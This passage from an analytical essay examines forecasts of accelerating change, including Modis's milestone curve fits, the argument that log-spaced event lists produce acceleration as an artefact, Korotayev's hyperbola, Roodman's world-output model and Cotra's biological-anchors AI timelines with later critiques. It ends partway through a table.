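The S-curve fitted better, at what Modis called a 70% confidence level against 30% for the exponential. Each percentage is roughly how often random errors would produce a fit at least as poor as the one Modis found if that curve were true, not the probability that the curve is true. Both percentages are high enough that a statistician would reject neither curve.

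A more direct comparison favours Modis. Chi-square, his measure of misfit, fell from 28.3 to 20.2 when he added the S-curve's one extra constant. That would normally be good evidence for the constant, but the result depends on the size of the errors. For milestones with only one entry, including the most recent, Modis had no spread to calculate an error from, so he "arbitrarily" used the average error.

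Within the data, the two fitted curves differ most over the last gap, between the transistor and the internet. The exponential gives 29 years and the S-curve gives 42, while the two dates on Modis's own list are 45 years apart. If he had added the personal computer at about 1975, as Kurzweil did on "Countdown to Singularity", the 45 years would have split into gaps of 25 and 20. For those two gaps the exponential gives 29 and 13 years and the S-curve gives 42 and 38, so both would have been closer to the exponential, and this one extra event could have reversed the result.

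The choice of curve makes an enormous difference to the forecast. In 2002, Modis counted forward from 2000 and expected the next milestone around 2038 if the S-curve was right. He later counted from 1995, the date of the internet milestone, which brought it forward to 2033. His 2012 chapter gives these dates:

| Milestone after the internet | Exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2009 | 2033 |
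| 2nd | 2015 | 2078 |
| 3rd | 2018 | 2146 |
| 4th | 2020 | 2270 |
| 5th | 2021 | 2515 |

The exponential is a function of milestone number rather than year. It makes each gap between milestones less than half the one before, so infinitely many milestones fit into about 25 years. Modis found this absurd and counted it as a common-sense argument for the S-curve.

The S-curve also has absurd implications. Its peak is around 1990, and because the curve is symmetrical, Modis inferred that the universe is about halfway through its life and will end in roughly another 15 billion years. He based this on a pattern in lists of human interests, and nothing in the fit concerns stars or the expansion of space.

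Modis also fitted an S-curve to Coren's list and got a peak around 1860. He called this "exceptionally good agreement" with 1990, but added that it must be partly luck. The 130-year gap is more than five times the gap between 2009 and 2033, the dates he wanted to use to decide between the curves.

### Which milestones arrived

By 2012, the first milestone predicted by the exponential was overdue, and Modis saw no obvious candidate for it. People had recognised the importance of the internet as it spread, and of nuclear energy before anyone had harnessed it. About ten years later, Modis's update of *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* still found no candidates. The exponential had predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and "we have seen none". He suggested that the milestone that the S-curve predicted for about 2033 might be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology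 and bioengineering.

How much this weakens the case for the exponential depends on how precise the forecast was. Modis had earlier estimated that its final date could be off by more than 20 years, so a milestone due in 2008 could arrive in the 2020s without contradicting the forecast. Three missing milestones in a row, if they really are missing, would still be hard to reconcile with the steady acceleration on Kurzweil's charts.

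That depends on which events count as turning points. Someone who counts the smartphone could date it to 2007, within a year or two of the exponential's first milestone. Modis, who assembled the data, wrote that a woman told him he should have included Facebook because it was just as important as the internet. He wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, or whether people a thousand years from now would know what Facebook was. He also suggested that there might be no acceleration at all. People remember fewer events from further back, and he thought this alone would be enough to explain the exponential pattern of his milestones.

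In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) added AI to the list and restricted the data to 14 milestones in human history, from the domestication of fire to AI. He dated AI to 2023 and rated it as comparable in importance to the internet. He also changed the date for fire from 325,000 years ago, as in the canonical set, to 700,000. He now places the peak of complexity "around our times" and the next milestone in 2050–2052.

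The new milestone, AI, came 28 years after the internet. The S-curve had predicted a gap of 38 years and the exponential 13, so the S-curve did somewhat better. But 28 years is much shorter than the 45 years between the transistor and the internet, so by Modis's own rule, change was still speeding up. His case for a slowdown depends on the next gap, which he expects to be 27 to 29 years, about the same as the last one. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* also acknowledges that every milestone before the Renaissance follows a purely exponential trend and has little effect on the shape of the bell curve. The evidence for a peak therefore comes from the handful of recent events for which Modis relied most on his own judgement.

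Modis chose the recent milestones himself, then ruled that three predicted ones had not occurred and that a later one had. His rulings are defensible, and he was more open than Kurzweil about the weaknesses of his data. But he never set a test in advance that someone else could have used to decide whether a milestone had occurred. Another expert could also have continued the series differently. In 2002 Modis left out two of Boyer's events, "Human activities devastate species and the environment" and the disappearance of humans, as "futuristic". He brought them back in his 2006 review as an alternative to the singularity, and suspected that many scientists would accept the first as the next milestone, due between 2008 and 2033.

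## How the choice of events builds in acceleration

A list-maker can produce the straight line on Kurzweil's charts without choosing any event to fit it, so arguments over single milestones matter less than they seem to. The blog post *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006) showed how. Suppose someone wants to list events over billions of years and include a few recent ones, so that readers can relate the list to their own time. On an ordinary timeline, all of recorded history would disappear into the right-hand edge, so list-makers usually use a logarithmic one. If they spread events evenly along it, the number of years between events necessarily shrinks toward the present, which produces the acceleration.

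### Even spacing on a logarithmic timeline

Let t be the number of years between one event and the present, and t′ the number for the next event.

1. Even spacing on a logarithmic timeline means that log t − log t′ is the same for every pair of neighbouring events.
2. A difference of logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, so t/t′ is also the same for every pair. Call this ratio r.
3. The gap between the two events is t − t′ = t − t/r = (1 − 1/r) × t.

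The time from each event to the next is therefore a fixed share of how long ago the event happened. Plotting the first against the second on a log-log chart gives a straight line with a slope of one, whatever the events are.

Modis's own list of 25 milestones runs from the Big Bang, which he dates to 15 billion years ago, to the internet, 5 years ago. Their ages shrink by a factor of three billion over 24 steps, so if they were evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, each milestone would be about 2.5 times as old as the next. The gap between the two would then be about 0.6 of the older one's age. The table compares this prediction with seven of his entries.

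| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Actual gap, years | Predicted gap, years | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First life | 3.8 billion | 2.8 billion | 2.3 billion | 0.74 |
| Cambrian explosion | 530 million | 330 million | 320 million | 0.62 |
| First stone tools | 2.6 million | 1.6 million | 1.6 million | 0.62 |
| Agriculture | 10,000 | 5,000 | 6,000 | 0.50 |
| Democracy | 2,500 | 500 | 1,500 | 0.20 |
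| Industrial Revolution | 225 | 125 | 130 | 0.56 |
| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 50 | 45 | 30 | 0.90 |

Between the first and last rows, the gap shrinks about 60-million-fold, while the share stays within a factor of five. Of the 24 shares on the full list, 18 lie between 0.47 and 0.74. The typical share had to be near 0.6, because the first date, the last date and the number of entries fix the average step. The list is informative mainly in how Modis filled the range between those dates, which he did fairly evenly.

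The blog post tested the idea on Modis's data with linear axes and got an R² of 0.7. (R² measures how much of the variation a fitted line accounts for, with 1 as a perfect fit.) The post treats anything below 0.8 as a weak fit. On linear axes, a few dots from the first billions of years decide the result, so it is little evidence about human history. On log axes, the R² for Modis's list is above 0.99, but almost any list would score as high if, like this one, its horizontal positions covered more than eight orders of magnitude and its shares varied by less than one.

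### Lists that do not accelerate

No gap can be longer than the time between its first event and the present, so every dot lies on or below the chart's diagonal. But the dots need not run parallel to the diagonal, so Kelly went too far when he wrote that "ANY log-log graph of a function will show a singularity at Time 0". A list with equal gaps in calendar time gives a flat row of dots. One of Modis's sources, the UCLA list, comes close to this, with six consecutive gaps of about 100 million years from the first animals without backbones through the first flowering plants to humans.

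Johanson and Edgar's list, which dates only human ancestors and relatives, is a better example because the gaps between its entries stay about the same length nearly throughout. The first seven gaps average 300,000 years and the last six average 367,000. On the milestone chart's line, the last gap should be about a fifteenth of the first, but in this list the two are equal. The list covers a short stretch of the past, so the specialists who dated the species had no need to leave out older ones.

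A list that covers nine orders of magnitude with a few dozen events is different, because equal steps in time would be too long. Twenty-four equal steps from the Big Bang to the present would each last 625 million years, and everything since the Cambrian explosion would fall inside the last one. Anyone who wants both the Big Bang and the internet has to include a few events from each order of magnitude in between. The exact number has little effect on the line. With two evenly spaced events per order of magnitude, the gap after each event is 0.68 of the time from that event to the present. With five, it is 0.37. If each order of magnitude takes up a centimetre on the chart, the two lines are less than 3 millimetres apart, so the number of events can vary quite a lot from one order of magnitude to the next and the points will still fall close to a straight line.

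The line also depends on counting time back from the observer. Modis's first entry combines the Big Bang with the appearance of quarks, protons and atoms. Physicists place the first protons within the first second and the first atoms about 380,000 years later. A separate dot for protons would lie more than four orders of magnitude below the line. Cosmic events cluster near the beginning, so a timeline that starts at the Big Bang can show change slowing down. *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History* (Korotayev, 2024) describes such a slowdown in the evolution of the universe, lasting a few billion years.

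### "So what happened?"

In September 2005, the political blogger Kevin Drum accepted most of the argument of Kurzweil's book in *The Singularity*, a Washington Monthly post, including the forecast of brain-equivalent hardware in about 20 years. But he objected to the chart "Countdown to Singularity", which stopped about 30 years before the present. When he extended it to the previous month, it implied that major inventions should now be arriving about a week apart and that the singularity should be imminent rather than 40 years away.

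The derivation explains Drum's result. If the gap after each event is about half the time from that event to the present, then an event from a month ago should be followed by another two weeks later, and an event from yesterday by another within twelve hours. Drum's estimate of a week is close enough, given that he drew his line on a scanned page. Someone in 1805 who extended a similar chart to the previous month would have got the same answer.

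Kurzweil replied by email that a log-log plot should not be extended, partly because a logarithmic time axis cannot run into the future. But Drum had extended the line only from about 1975 to August 2005, which was already past. If the line described the pace of major inventions, it should have held for those thirty years too, and Kurzweil did not explain in his email why it didn't.

Kelly then took up Drum's extension and made it general. If Benjamin Franklin had drawn the chart in 1800, he argued, it would have shown a singularity in 1800, and the same would have been true at the invention of radio or the appearance of cities. Franklin died in 1790, but the canonical milestones make it possible to try the experiment. Someone who counts back from 1800 and leaves out everything after the steam engine gets these shares for the last four gaps:

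| Milestone | Share, counting from 1800 | Share, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel and writing | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Democracy | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Zero and decimals | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Renaissance | 0.93 | 0.58 |

The last dot would sit a little high, but no higher than the transistor's dot does on Kurzweil's printed chart. The earlier dots would hardly move. Kelly was therefore nearly right about how the chart would have looked, though his general claim about log-log graphs was wrong.

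An observer in the past would also have chosen different events. Technology Liberation Front's *A Cute Gimmick* (2006) presents an imaginary chart from 1906, with the printing press 450 years back, the steam engine 200, the railway 100, the telegraph 70, the telephone 30 and radio 12. The gaps shrink from 250 years to 18, and the post concludes that humans looked set to "transcend biology around 1945". The list illustrates the point but isn't evidence for it, since it was written in 2006 for that purpose.

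According to the same post, Drum's extension is "a little unfair" to Kurzweil, but a chart titled "Countdown to Singularity" clearly portrays the present as special. Kurzweil also counted the telephone, electricity and radio as one event, a choice the post questions. If he had separated them by about 15 years each, the dots would have fallen well below the line. By the post's account, major inventions have arrived every 15 to 20 years since the Industrial Revolution, so the dots at the right-hand end of the chart would form a flat row.

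Kurzweil replied to Kelly in May 2006, calling Drum's extension "utterly invalid" on the same grounds as before. He recommended that anyone who wanted to extend a trend use a different chart in the book, which has a linear time axis and shows how long technologies such as the telephone, television and mobile phone took to reach mass use.

His hardware forecasts survive the criticism, because they never relied on extending a log-log line. He also gives up the milestone chart as a reason to expect anything by a particular date. But his replies don't support his remaining claim, that the chart shows past acceleration, because events spaced evenly on a log scale produce the same slope whether or not the pace of change has altered. Few people doubt that technology now changes faster than species evolve, which Technology Liberation Front calls "obviously right", but the chart's slope can't measure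 how much faster.

The adoption chart is better because other people can check when a technology started spreading and when it finished, but it has a milder form of the same fault. A technology introduced ten years ago can appear on the chart only if it spread within ten years, so the chart omits slow recent technologies but includes slow old ones. Including technologies that are still spreading would correct for this.

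### Memory and population

The blog post assumes that a list-maker uses a logarithmic timeline, at least implicitly. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the computer scientist Schmidhuber suggested that human memory may produce the same spacing. Societies might give equal space, in both memory and history books, to each successively longer interval of the past, so that the period from two to four lifetimes ago would get as much space as the period from four to eight. A historian who picked the most prominent events from such a record would unintentionally produce a list evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. Collecting more lists would not correct this bias, because all the compilers would be drawing on the same thinned-out record.

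Schmidhuber's own list shows how well chosen events can fit an accelerating pattern. He set an end point at 2040 and counted back in lifetimes of 80 years. Modern humans began to spread from Africa 512 lifetimes before 2040, the bow and arrow appeared at 256, agriculture at 128 and writing at 64. The halving continues down to the personal computer and the World Wide Web, half a lifetime before 2040. He allowed each date an error of about 10%. In 2006 he left the next slot open, a quarter of a lifetime before the end point, in 2020, and Modis's later date for AI, 2023, is close enough to fill it.

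He then told readers to take the list "with a grain of salt". He was born in 1963 and could not expect to live long past 2040, and he was very interested in seeing the end point, so he had a motive to notice patterns that suited him. He also imagined a historian in 1525 who dated printing in the West to 1444, the European discovery of America to 48 years later and the Reformation to 24 years after that. If the gaps between events kept halving, history would converge in 1540.

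Another explanation accepts that milestones have become more frequent but attributes this to population growth rather than to complexity feeding on itself. *Two breakthroughs per century per billion people* (2006), by the blogger who derived the artefact, compared Modis's milestones with world population over the past two thousand years. On a log-log chart, the two lines had the same slope. The post argued that more people have more ideas, and that if the number of milestones per person is constant, no other force is needed to explain the acceleration. It put the constant at roughly two milestones per century per billion people. The canonical dates give a lower figure. The gap of 45 years after 1950 amounts to 2.2 milestones per century among about 2.5 billion people, or 0.9 per billion, and the gap after 1900 gives about 1.2. The rate is still steady enough for the argument, which does not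 depend on its exact value.

The population account, unlike Kurzweil's, predicts that milestones should slow as population growth slows. Modis (2026) makes a similar link, noting that his bell-shaped curve for milestones parallels the rate of world population growth.

About half of the milestones on the canonical list predate humans, so population cannot explain them. This led the blogger to the selection argument, which applies to the whole list. The blogger suspected that population was still the main cause over the historical period, with some contribution from selection, but had not tested this and doubted that a test would be worth the effort with such sparse and arbitrary data.

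### A hyperbola ending in 2029

The most ambitious defence of the pattern comes from Andrey Korotayev, who studies long-run history at the Higher School of Economics in Moscow. In *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, he took the canonical milestones and turned each gap into a rate by dividing one by its length. A gap of 50 years becomes a rate of 0.02 milestones per year. He then looked for the curve that fitted these rates best, leaving out the Big Bang, and found:

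rate = 2.054/(2029 − t)

Here t is the calendar year, and the R² is 0.999. The growth is hyperbolic, with a mathematical singularity in 2029. Korotayev criticised Kurzweil for calling the growth in his own data exponential.

Korotayev repeated the exercise with a list by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov, who had been the first to convert the gaps between milestones into rates. The best-fitting curve had almost the same form, with a constant of 1.886 and a singularity in 2027. Korotayev had been sceptical at first and had many complaints about how both men chose, described and dated their milestones, but this agreement changed his mind.

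But evenly log-spaced events give the same formula. If each gap is a share s of the time remaining before the end point T, the gap at time t is s × (T − t) and the rate is (1/s)/(T − t), or 2/(T − t) when s is one half. Korotayev himself describes the pattern in nearly these terms: each time the remaining time shrinks tenfold, the rate rises tenfold, from one milestone per hundred thousand years to one per millennium two steps later and then one per century. In other words, the list has the same number of events in every order of magnitude of time remaining.

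His constants can be estimated from only the first and last dates in each list, the number of steps between them, and the fitted end point, as the next table shows.

| List | Steps | First and last events, years before the end point | Constant if evenly spaced | Korotayev's constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical milestones | 26 | 10 billion and 34 | 1.9 | 2.05 |
| Panov | 19 | 4 billion and 36 | 1.6 | 1.89 |

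The estimates are slightly low because real spacing is uneven and because Panov's best curve raises the remaining time to the power 1.01 instead of 1. They still show that the constant measures how many events the compiler listed per order of magnitude. The constant also depends on which point in each gap the rate is assigned to. Korotayev used the start, and he notes that using the midpoint gives a constant closer to 1 than to 2. For an evenly spaced list, switching to the midpoint lowers the constant by exactly 0.5.

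The end date of 2029 depends on very few events. Each milestone implies its own end date, equal to the milestone's date plus 2.054 times the gap to the next milestone.

| Milestone | Date used | Implied end date |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 437 BC | 1611 |
| Zero and decimals | 560 | 2411 |
| Renaissance | 1461 | 2106 |
| Industrial Revolution | 1775 | 2032 |
| Modern physics | 1900 | 2003 |
| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 1950 | 2042 |

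Only the last three milestones fall within a few decades of 2029. Older milestones hardly affect the choice of end point. Moving it from 2029 to 2000 shortens the time between the invention of the wheel and the end point by 0.6%, but shortens the time from the transistor by more than a third. The R² of 0.999 reflects a fit to billions of years of data, but the end point depends on the recent events, which Modis supplied largely on his own judgement.

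### The case that the pattern is real

Korotayev's main argument is that Modis and Panov worked independently. Modis, in Geneva, relied on Western works in English. Panov, in Moscow, cited 18 Russian works, nine Western works in Russian translation and only three works in English for his first list. They had no source in common. Their lists also differ. One has 27 milestones and the other has 20, and only the origin of life has more or less the same name and date in both. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten milestones and Panov seven, and few of them match.

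This rules out copying but not the artefact. Both men lived around the year 2000, covered billions of years with a few dozen events or fewer, and ended their lists in their own time, which is enough to produce the formula. The differences between the lists may even count against Korotayev, because if two compilers can choose largely different events and get the same curve, the curve can't depend much on the events. He could reply that two people who sample the same accelerating process would also get the same curve from different samples. The fit alone can't show which explanation is right.

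Korotayev's other argument is stronger because it uses world population, which nobody selects for being interesting. Population also followed a hyperbola until the early 1970s. Heinz von Foerster and colleagues had fitted that curve in 1960, with an end point in 2027. Korotayev cites calculations by Alexey Fomin in which population grew by a factor of about 2.8 from one of Panov's milestones to the next, while the gaps between milestones shrank by a factor of 2.5 to 2.8. He concludes that the pace of milestones was proportional to population, and that both are part of one process, in which more people produce more inventions and inventions support more people.

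The match between Fomin's two factors proves less than it appears to. If population is proportional to 1/(T − t), and each milestone is 2.7 times closer to T than the one before, population must grow 2.7-fold between milestones. Any list with that spacing would give the same match, including one generated at random around it. The population record is good evidence that something in human history accelerated for a long time, but it isn't evidence about the three or four billion years before humans, where the same formula fits just as well.

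Korotayev does not expect a singularity. He thinks the pace of milestones is already slowing, as population growth has been since the 1970s. He interprets a date such as 2029 as being near a turning point after which change slows for the long term. He also attributes the closeness of the three end dates, 2027, 2027 and 2029, largely to coincidence. Panov's own method gave 2004 for the same list.

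### How to tell the readings apart

The best test would be to compare lists of major events compiled in 1700, 1800 and 1900. If the acceleration is real, all of them should point to an end date in the twenty-first century. If it comes from the observer's position, each should point to a date soon after it was compiled. Cutting off a modern list at 1800 is no substitute, because a modern compiler chose which older events to include.

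Korotayev mentions earlier attempts to calculate an end date. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams calculated two, 1921 and 2025. In 2001 the Russian researcher Sergey Grinchenko got 1981, and in 2003 Panov got 2004. Three of the four dates lie within twenty years of the year they were calculated, which hints at the artefact. But Adams's 2025 is far outside that range, and the methods differ too much for four results to settle the question.

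A researcher could also set a rule for what counts as a milestone before looking at the dates. For example, the rule could count each doubling of a society's energy use per person, which would apply equally strictly to the Bronze Age and the twentieth century. Johanson and Edgar's list roughly does this for human evolution, since the appearance of a new species is a fairly uniform standard, and the list shows no acceleration. Korotayev could fairly object that a new species of *Australopithecus* is not a major jump in complexity, but he would then need a standard of complexity that does not depend on the list-maker's sense of importance.

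New milestones are a weak test. Taken literally, the hyperbola that ends in 2029 predicted the next three for about 2012, 2020 and 2024. Modis accepted only one, AI, dated to 2023. By the same rule as in the table above, the 28 years between the internet and AI imply an end date of 2053. This later end date counts against a singularity in 2029, but both the artefact and Korotayev's slowdown would produce it. Distinguishing between those two explanations will require a measured series, such as population or energy use, that continues through the turning point and doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of what was important.

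## Brain-compute estimates and world-output curves in reports of 2020 and 2021

In 2020 two researchers at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation that funds work on AI safety, produced in effect more careful versions of the old charts. David Roodman used a measured series, world economic output, where Kurzweil had used a list of milestones. Ajeya Cotra replaced the single line marked "human brain" with a spread of estimates of the computing needed to train an AI system that transforms the world.

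### World output instead of milestones

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) studied gross world product, the value of everything people produce in a year, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. It rose from $1.6 billion to $73.6 trillion in 1990 dollars. On a semi-log plot the points curve upward, so output has grown faster than exponentially. Roodman then put the horizontal axis on a log scale too, counting the years left until 2047, and the points fell close to a straight line.

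Roodman's chart resembles the milestone chart, with the same log-log axes and countdown to a date, but it plots world output instead of a list of events. Historians' estimates of output in 1500 may be wrong, but nobody has to judge whether that year was important enough to include. The straight line also means more, because an economy growing at a constant rate would trace a curve on these axes, which Roodman drew for comparison, whereas milestones spaced evenly on a logarithmic timeline fall on a line automatically. He also estimated the end date from the data instead of counting back from his own time.

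A straight line on these axes is a power law. The values Roodman gives for his line imply roughly this formula:

output = $31 quadrillion / (2047 − year)^1.8

The formula gives $1.4 billion for 10,000 BCE and $77 trillion for 2019, both close to his data. It gives about $490 trillion for 2037, and in 2047 the denominator is zero, so output is infinite.

The formula's growth rate is 1.8 divided by the number of years left, or 0.015% a year in 10,000 BCE, 3.8% in 2000 and 6.4% in 2019. Actual output doubled from 2000 to 2019, growing by an average of 3.7% a year. Output was still close to the line in 2019, but its growth was no longer accelerating as the formula predicts. To stay on the line until 2026, output would have needed to grow by about 8% a year from 2019, more than twice the average for the previous two decades.

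Heinz von Foerster and colleagues used the same method on population in 1960. They plotted world population since the birth of Jesus, extended the fitted line and dated infinite population to Friday 13 November 2026, evidently as a joke. Actual population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020, far below the roughly 15% a year that a hyperbola reaching infinity in November 2026 implies for 2020.

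In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer extended the population series back a million years, and in 2000 another economist, Robin Hanson, switched to economic output. Roodman followed Hanson because he considered output a better indicator of a society's capacity to innovate. That argument is reasonable, but it also means that he set aside population, which had clearly departed from its curve, for output, which had slowed less.

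### One acceleration or several jumps

Roodman calculated world output in 10,000 BCE by multiplying an estimated population of four million by $400 a year, a standard figure for bare subsistence. Most people lived close to that level until 1800, so the early part of the series mostly reflects population estimates. McEvedy and Jones, whose population figures many researchers use, acknowledged that they had occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky" for their early estimates.

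The first two points are also 5,000 years apart. Output could have risen steadily between them, or stayed flat for millennia and jumped when farming spread, and either history would produce the same two points. The early data therefore can't show that growth sped up smoothly.

Roodman added random shocks to his model, so it generates many possible histories instead of one curve. In some of them the economy takes off by 3000 BCE, and in others it still has not by 5000 CE. To test the model on more recent centuries, he fitted it to the data up to 1700 and simulated the years to 1820. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. He repeated the exercise for 1870 and 1913, using all the earlier data each time, and actual output was again above the 90th percentile. If the model were right, any three given results would all be that high only once in a thousand tries. The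 four results since 1990 were all at low percentiles.

Roodman concluded that nineteenth-century growth departed from the earlier pattern, and that recent growth was slower and steadier than his model implied. Both departures are hard to see against the straight line, because on log axes even the Industrial Revolution moves the points only slightly.

Starting from 2019, Roodman's fitted model gives a median of 2047 for infinite output, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The model's probability that output never becomes infinite is one in 10^69. These figures allow for random events and for imprecision in the fit, but they depend on the model being correct, and Roodman's own test gives good reason to doubt that. Davidson, in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, describes a less extreme implication of the model, a 50% chance that world output will be growing by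 at least 30% a year by 2043. Standard extrapolations have it growing by about 3% or less.

### What Roodman made of infinity

Roodman also offered an economic explanation for the curve. In standard growth models, the economy turns labour, capital and skills into output, and technology determines how much output they produce. The economist Robert Solow assumed that technology improves at a fixed rate, which keeps growth steady. In Roodman's model, people can also invest part of their output in technology.

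In his example, an economy starts with one unit of each input and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, people invest enough to double every input. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4 units. Investment in each input then quadruples, raising each from 2 units to 6, and output rises ninefold to 36. Another round would multiply output by 49.

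Kurzweil's equations had a similar feedback loop, but only for computing. Roodman's covers the whole economy, and his power law is a special case of models that economists already use. But those models don't show whether growth will explode. Roodman acknowledged that Solow's assumption fits the fairly steady growth per person in industrial countries over the past century.

Roodman did not expect infinite output, because innovations take time to spread and any delay makes the projected output very large instead of infinite. His model also left out natural resources. When he added them in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, explosive growth could use them up and end in collapse. He took the infinity as a sign that the world economy is unstable in the long run and might one day shoot up or crash. He thought AI was the most plausible cause of another explosion,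 but he did not derive 2047 from anything about AI. The closeness of that date to Kurzweil's 2045 therefore adds little support for either.

### From one brain line to six anchors

Moravec and Kurzweil had predicted only when hardware could run a human-level program, and someone would still have to produce that program. Cotra asked when a developer could afford to produce one by training a neural network. She defined a "transformative model" as one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did if people ran many copies of it.

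Training compute is measured in total operations (FLOP), not operations per second (FLOP/s). Cotra used biology to estimate that total in six ways, which she called anchors, and weighted each by how plausible she found it. The table uses the medians and weights from Epoch AI's guide to her report.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | one brain's computing from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
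| Neural network, short horizon | brain-scale model, 1 second to 17 minutes per training example | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | brain-scale model with one parameter per byte of the human genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | the same as short horizon, but 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | the same, but 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | all computing by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

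She kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that every anchor is far too low.

Cotra gave most of the weight to the three neural-network anchors. She took 10^15 FLOP/s as her central figure for the brain, drawing on a report by Joe Carlsmith, and assumed that a transformative model would need about ten times as much, to allow for the possibility that artificial networks are less efficient. The result, 10^16, matches Kurzweil's 2005 estimate. She then estimated how many training examples a network of that size needs, based on how existing networks improve with size and data. The last factor is the "effective horizon length", roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network has improved it. This might be a second for sorting pictures of cats and dogs, or months for scientific research. Cotra considered the horizon length the largest uncertainty in her report.

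Her other two anchors, evolution and lifetime, are cruder. For evolution, she assumed about 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time, each computing about as much as a nematode worm. She raised the lifetime estimate because machines are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts, and because a low figure would have implied a substantial chance that existing AI projects were already large enough to be transformative.

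The animals from Moravec's chart also serve as a check here. In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), a summary of the report for general readers, Karnofsky puts GPT-3, the largest well-known language model of 2020, slightly below a mouse brain in size, and most earlier large models closer to a honeybee's. An intern at Open Philanthropy compared what AI systems and honeybees can do and concluded that AI could apparently match the most impressive honeybee abilities he could identify. Comparing abilities is a stronger check than writing an animal's name beside a computer's speed, but a match with honeybees is little evidence about the much larger step to humans.

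### When training becomes affordable

Cotra dropped the $1,000 machine and assumed that developers would spend whatever a project of this importance could justify. Three trends determine when they can afford the training:

- The price of computing halves every 2.5 years, and levels off after falling by six orders of magnitude.
- Spending on the largest training run rises quickly until 2025, then doubles every two years, up to 1% of the output of the world's largest economy.
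- Better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given result every two to three years, up to a limit that varies by anchor.

Unlike Kurzweil's formula, none of these long-run trends accelerates, and each has a ceiling.

By Karnofsky's figures, training a model ten times the size of a human brain on tasks that take days to months would have cost about a million trillion dollars in 2021. If a developer can eventually spend $1 trillion, the cost has to fall a millionfold, which takes 20 halvings. If cheaper hardware and better algorithms each halve the cost every 2.5 years, together they halve it every 15 months, and the training becomes affordable after 25 years, in 2046.

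Cotra combined all the anchors and their uncertainties into a probability for each year. She put the chance of transformative AI at about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. When she released the report in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she asked people not to post its key graphics on social media because the numbers were "very much in flux".

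In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median for transformative AI forward to about 2040 and raised her probability for 2030 to 15%. AI had progressed surprisingly fast, and she thought that training on short tasks might be enough. She had also loosened her definition of transformative AI, so her old and new medians do not refer to quite the same event.

Karnofsky also brought back a form of the milestone chart alongside the hardware forecast. A graphic in his summary shows past milestones in AI computing and future ones projected from Cotra's model. Below them are timelines of much longer periods, which he uses to show how unusual the present era is. He takes the dates for AI from the cost calculation and uses the milestones to illustrate the argument.

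### "The trick that never works"

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, attacked the method in an imaginary dialogue that begins in 1988. A fictional Moravec announces that strong AI will arrive around 2010, and a fictional Yudkowsky answers that this sounds very difficult to predict. The example is slightly unfair, because Moravec's date of 2010 was for the hardware of a $10 million supercomputer.

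Yudkowsky's main objection, which does not depend on that date, was that the anchors were unreliable and that someone would discover a new approach to AI that made the calculation irrelevant. In a passage that *Bio Anchors* reproduces, a fictional Open Philanthropy claims that its method would also have pointed to about 2050 if applied in earlier years. Yudkowsky replies that two years before the end of the world, someone will publish another biological estimate that puts AGI thirty years away.

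Karnofsky answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that the comparison with earlier forecasts did little to undermine the report, which he regarded as a tool for informing a forecast rather than a complete forecast. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful. He reasoned that training one enormous network by trial and error is a wasteful way to produce AI, so developers may well find a cheaper way before they can afford it.

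This defence works only if the wasteful method would succeed. Karnofsky granted that setting up enough practice at the hardest tasks might be too difficult, in which case transformative AI could arrive after the supposed upper bound. Cotra thought her model gave too much probability to the near future, because unforeseen obstacles could arise. She also thought it gave too little to the distant future, because researchers would probably have found other methods by then.

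### Which inputs proved wrong

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) attributes the late median mostly to an underestimate of growth in effective compute, which is the computing used in training multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. It draws on John Crox's 2025 review of a later model by Davidson, who had extended Cotra's work to account for AI speeding up its own development. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year. According to Epoch AI data, it actually grew 10.7-fold a year, as training compute grew 3.6-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold.

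The forecasts for hardware prices and spending were fairly close. Cotra and Davidson left out the growing length of training runs, but their largest error was in algorithmic progress, which they estimated at about 30% a year instead of 200%. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of her model.

Cotra's main source was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained image-recognition programs published between 2012 and 2019. They found that the computing needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 program, had halved every 16 months, a gain of 68% a year. Cotra assumed slower progress because she thought researchers could improve more easily on a narrow, well-defined test than on a transformative system. On a log scale, her adjustment accounts for about a third of the gap between 30% and 200%, and the rest comes from applying the image-recognition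 result to the largest AI systems. Astral Codex Ten's explanation is that matching AlexNet had become an easy task, with less room left for improvement.

The next table shows how much the growth rate matters. It starts from the roughly 10^23 FLOP used to train GPT-3 in 2020 and leaves out Cotra's ceilings. The first column uses 2.5-fold growth, the product of her three long-run trends.

| Anchor | 2.5-fold a year | 3.6-fold a year | 10.7-fold a year |
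|---|---|---|---|
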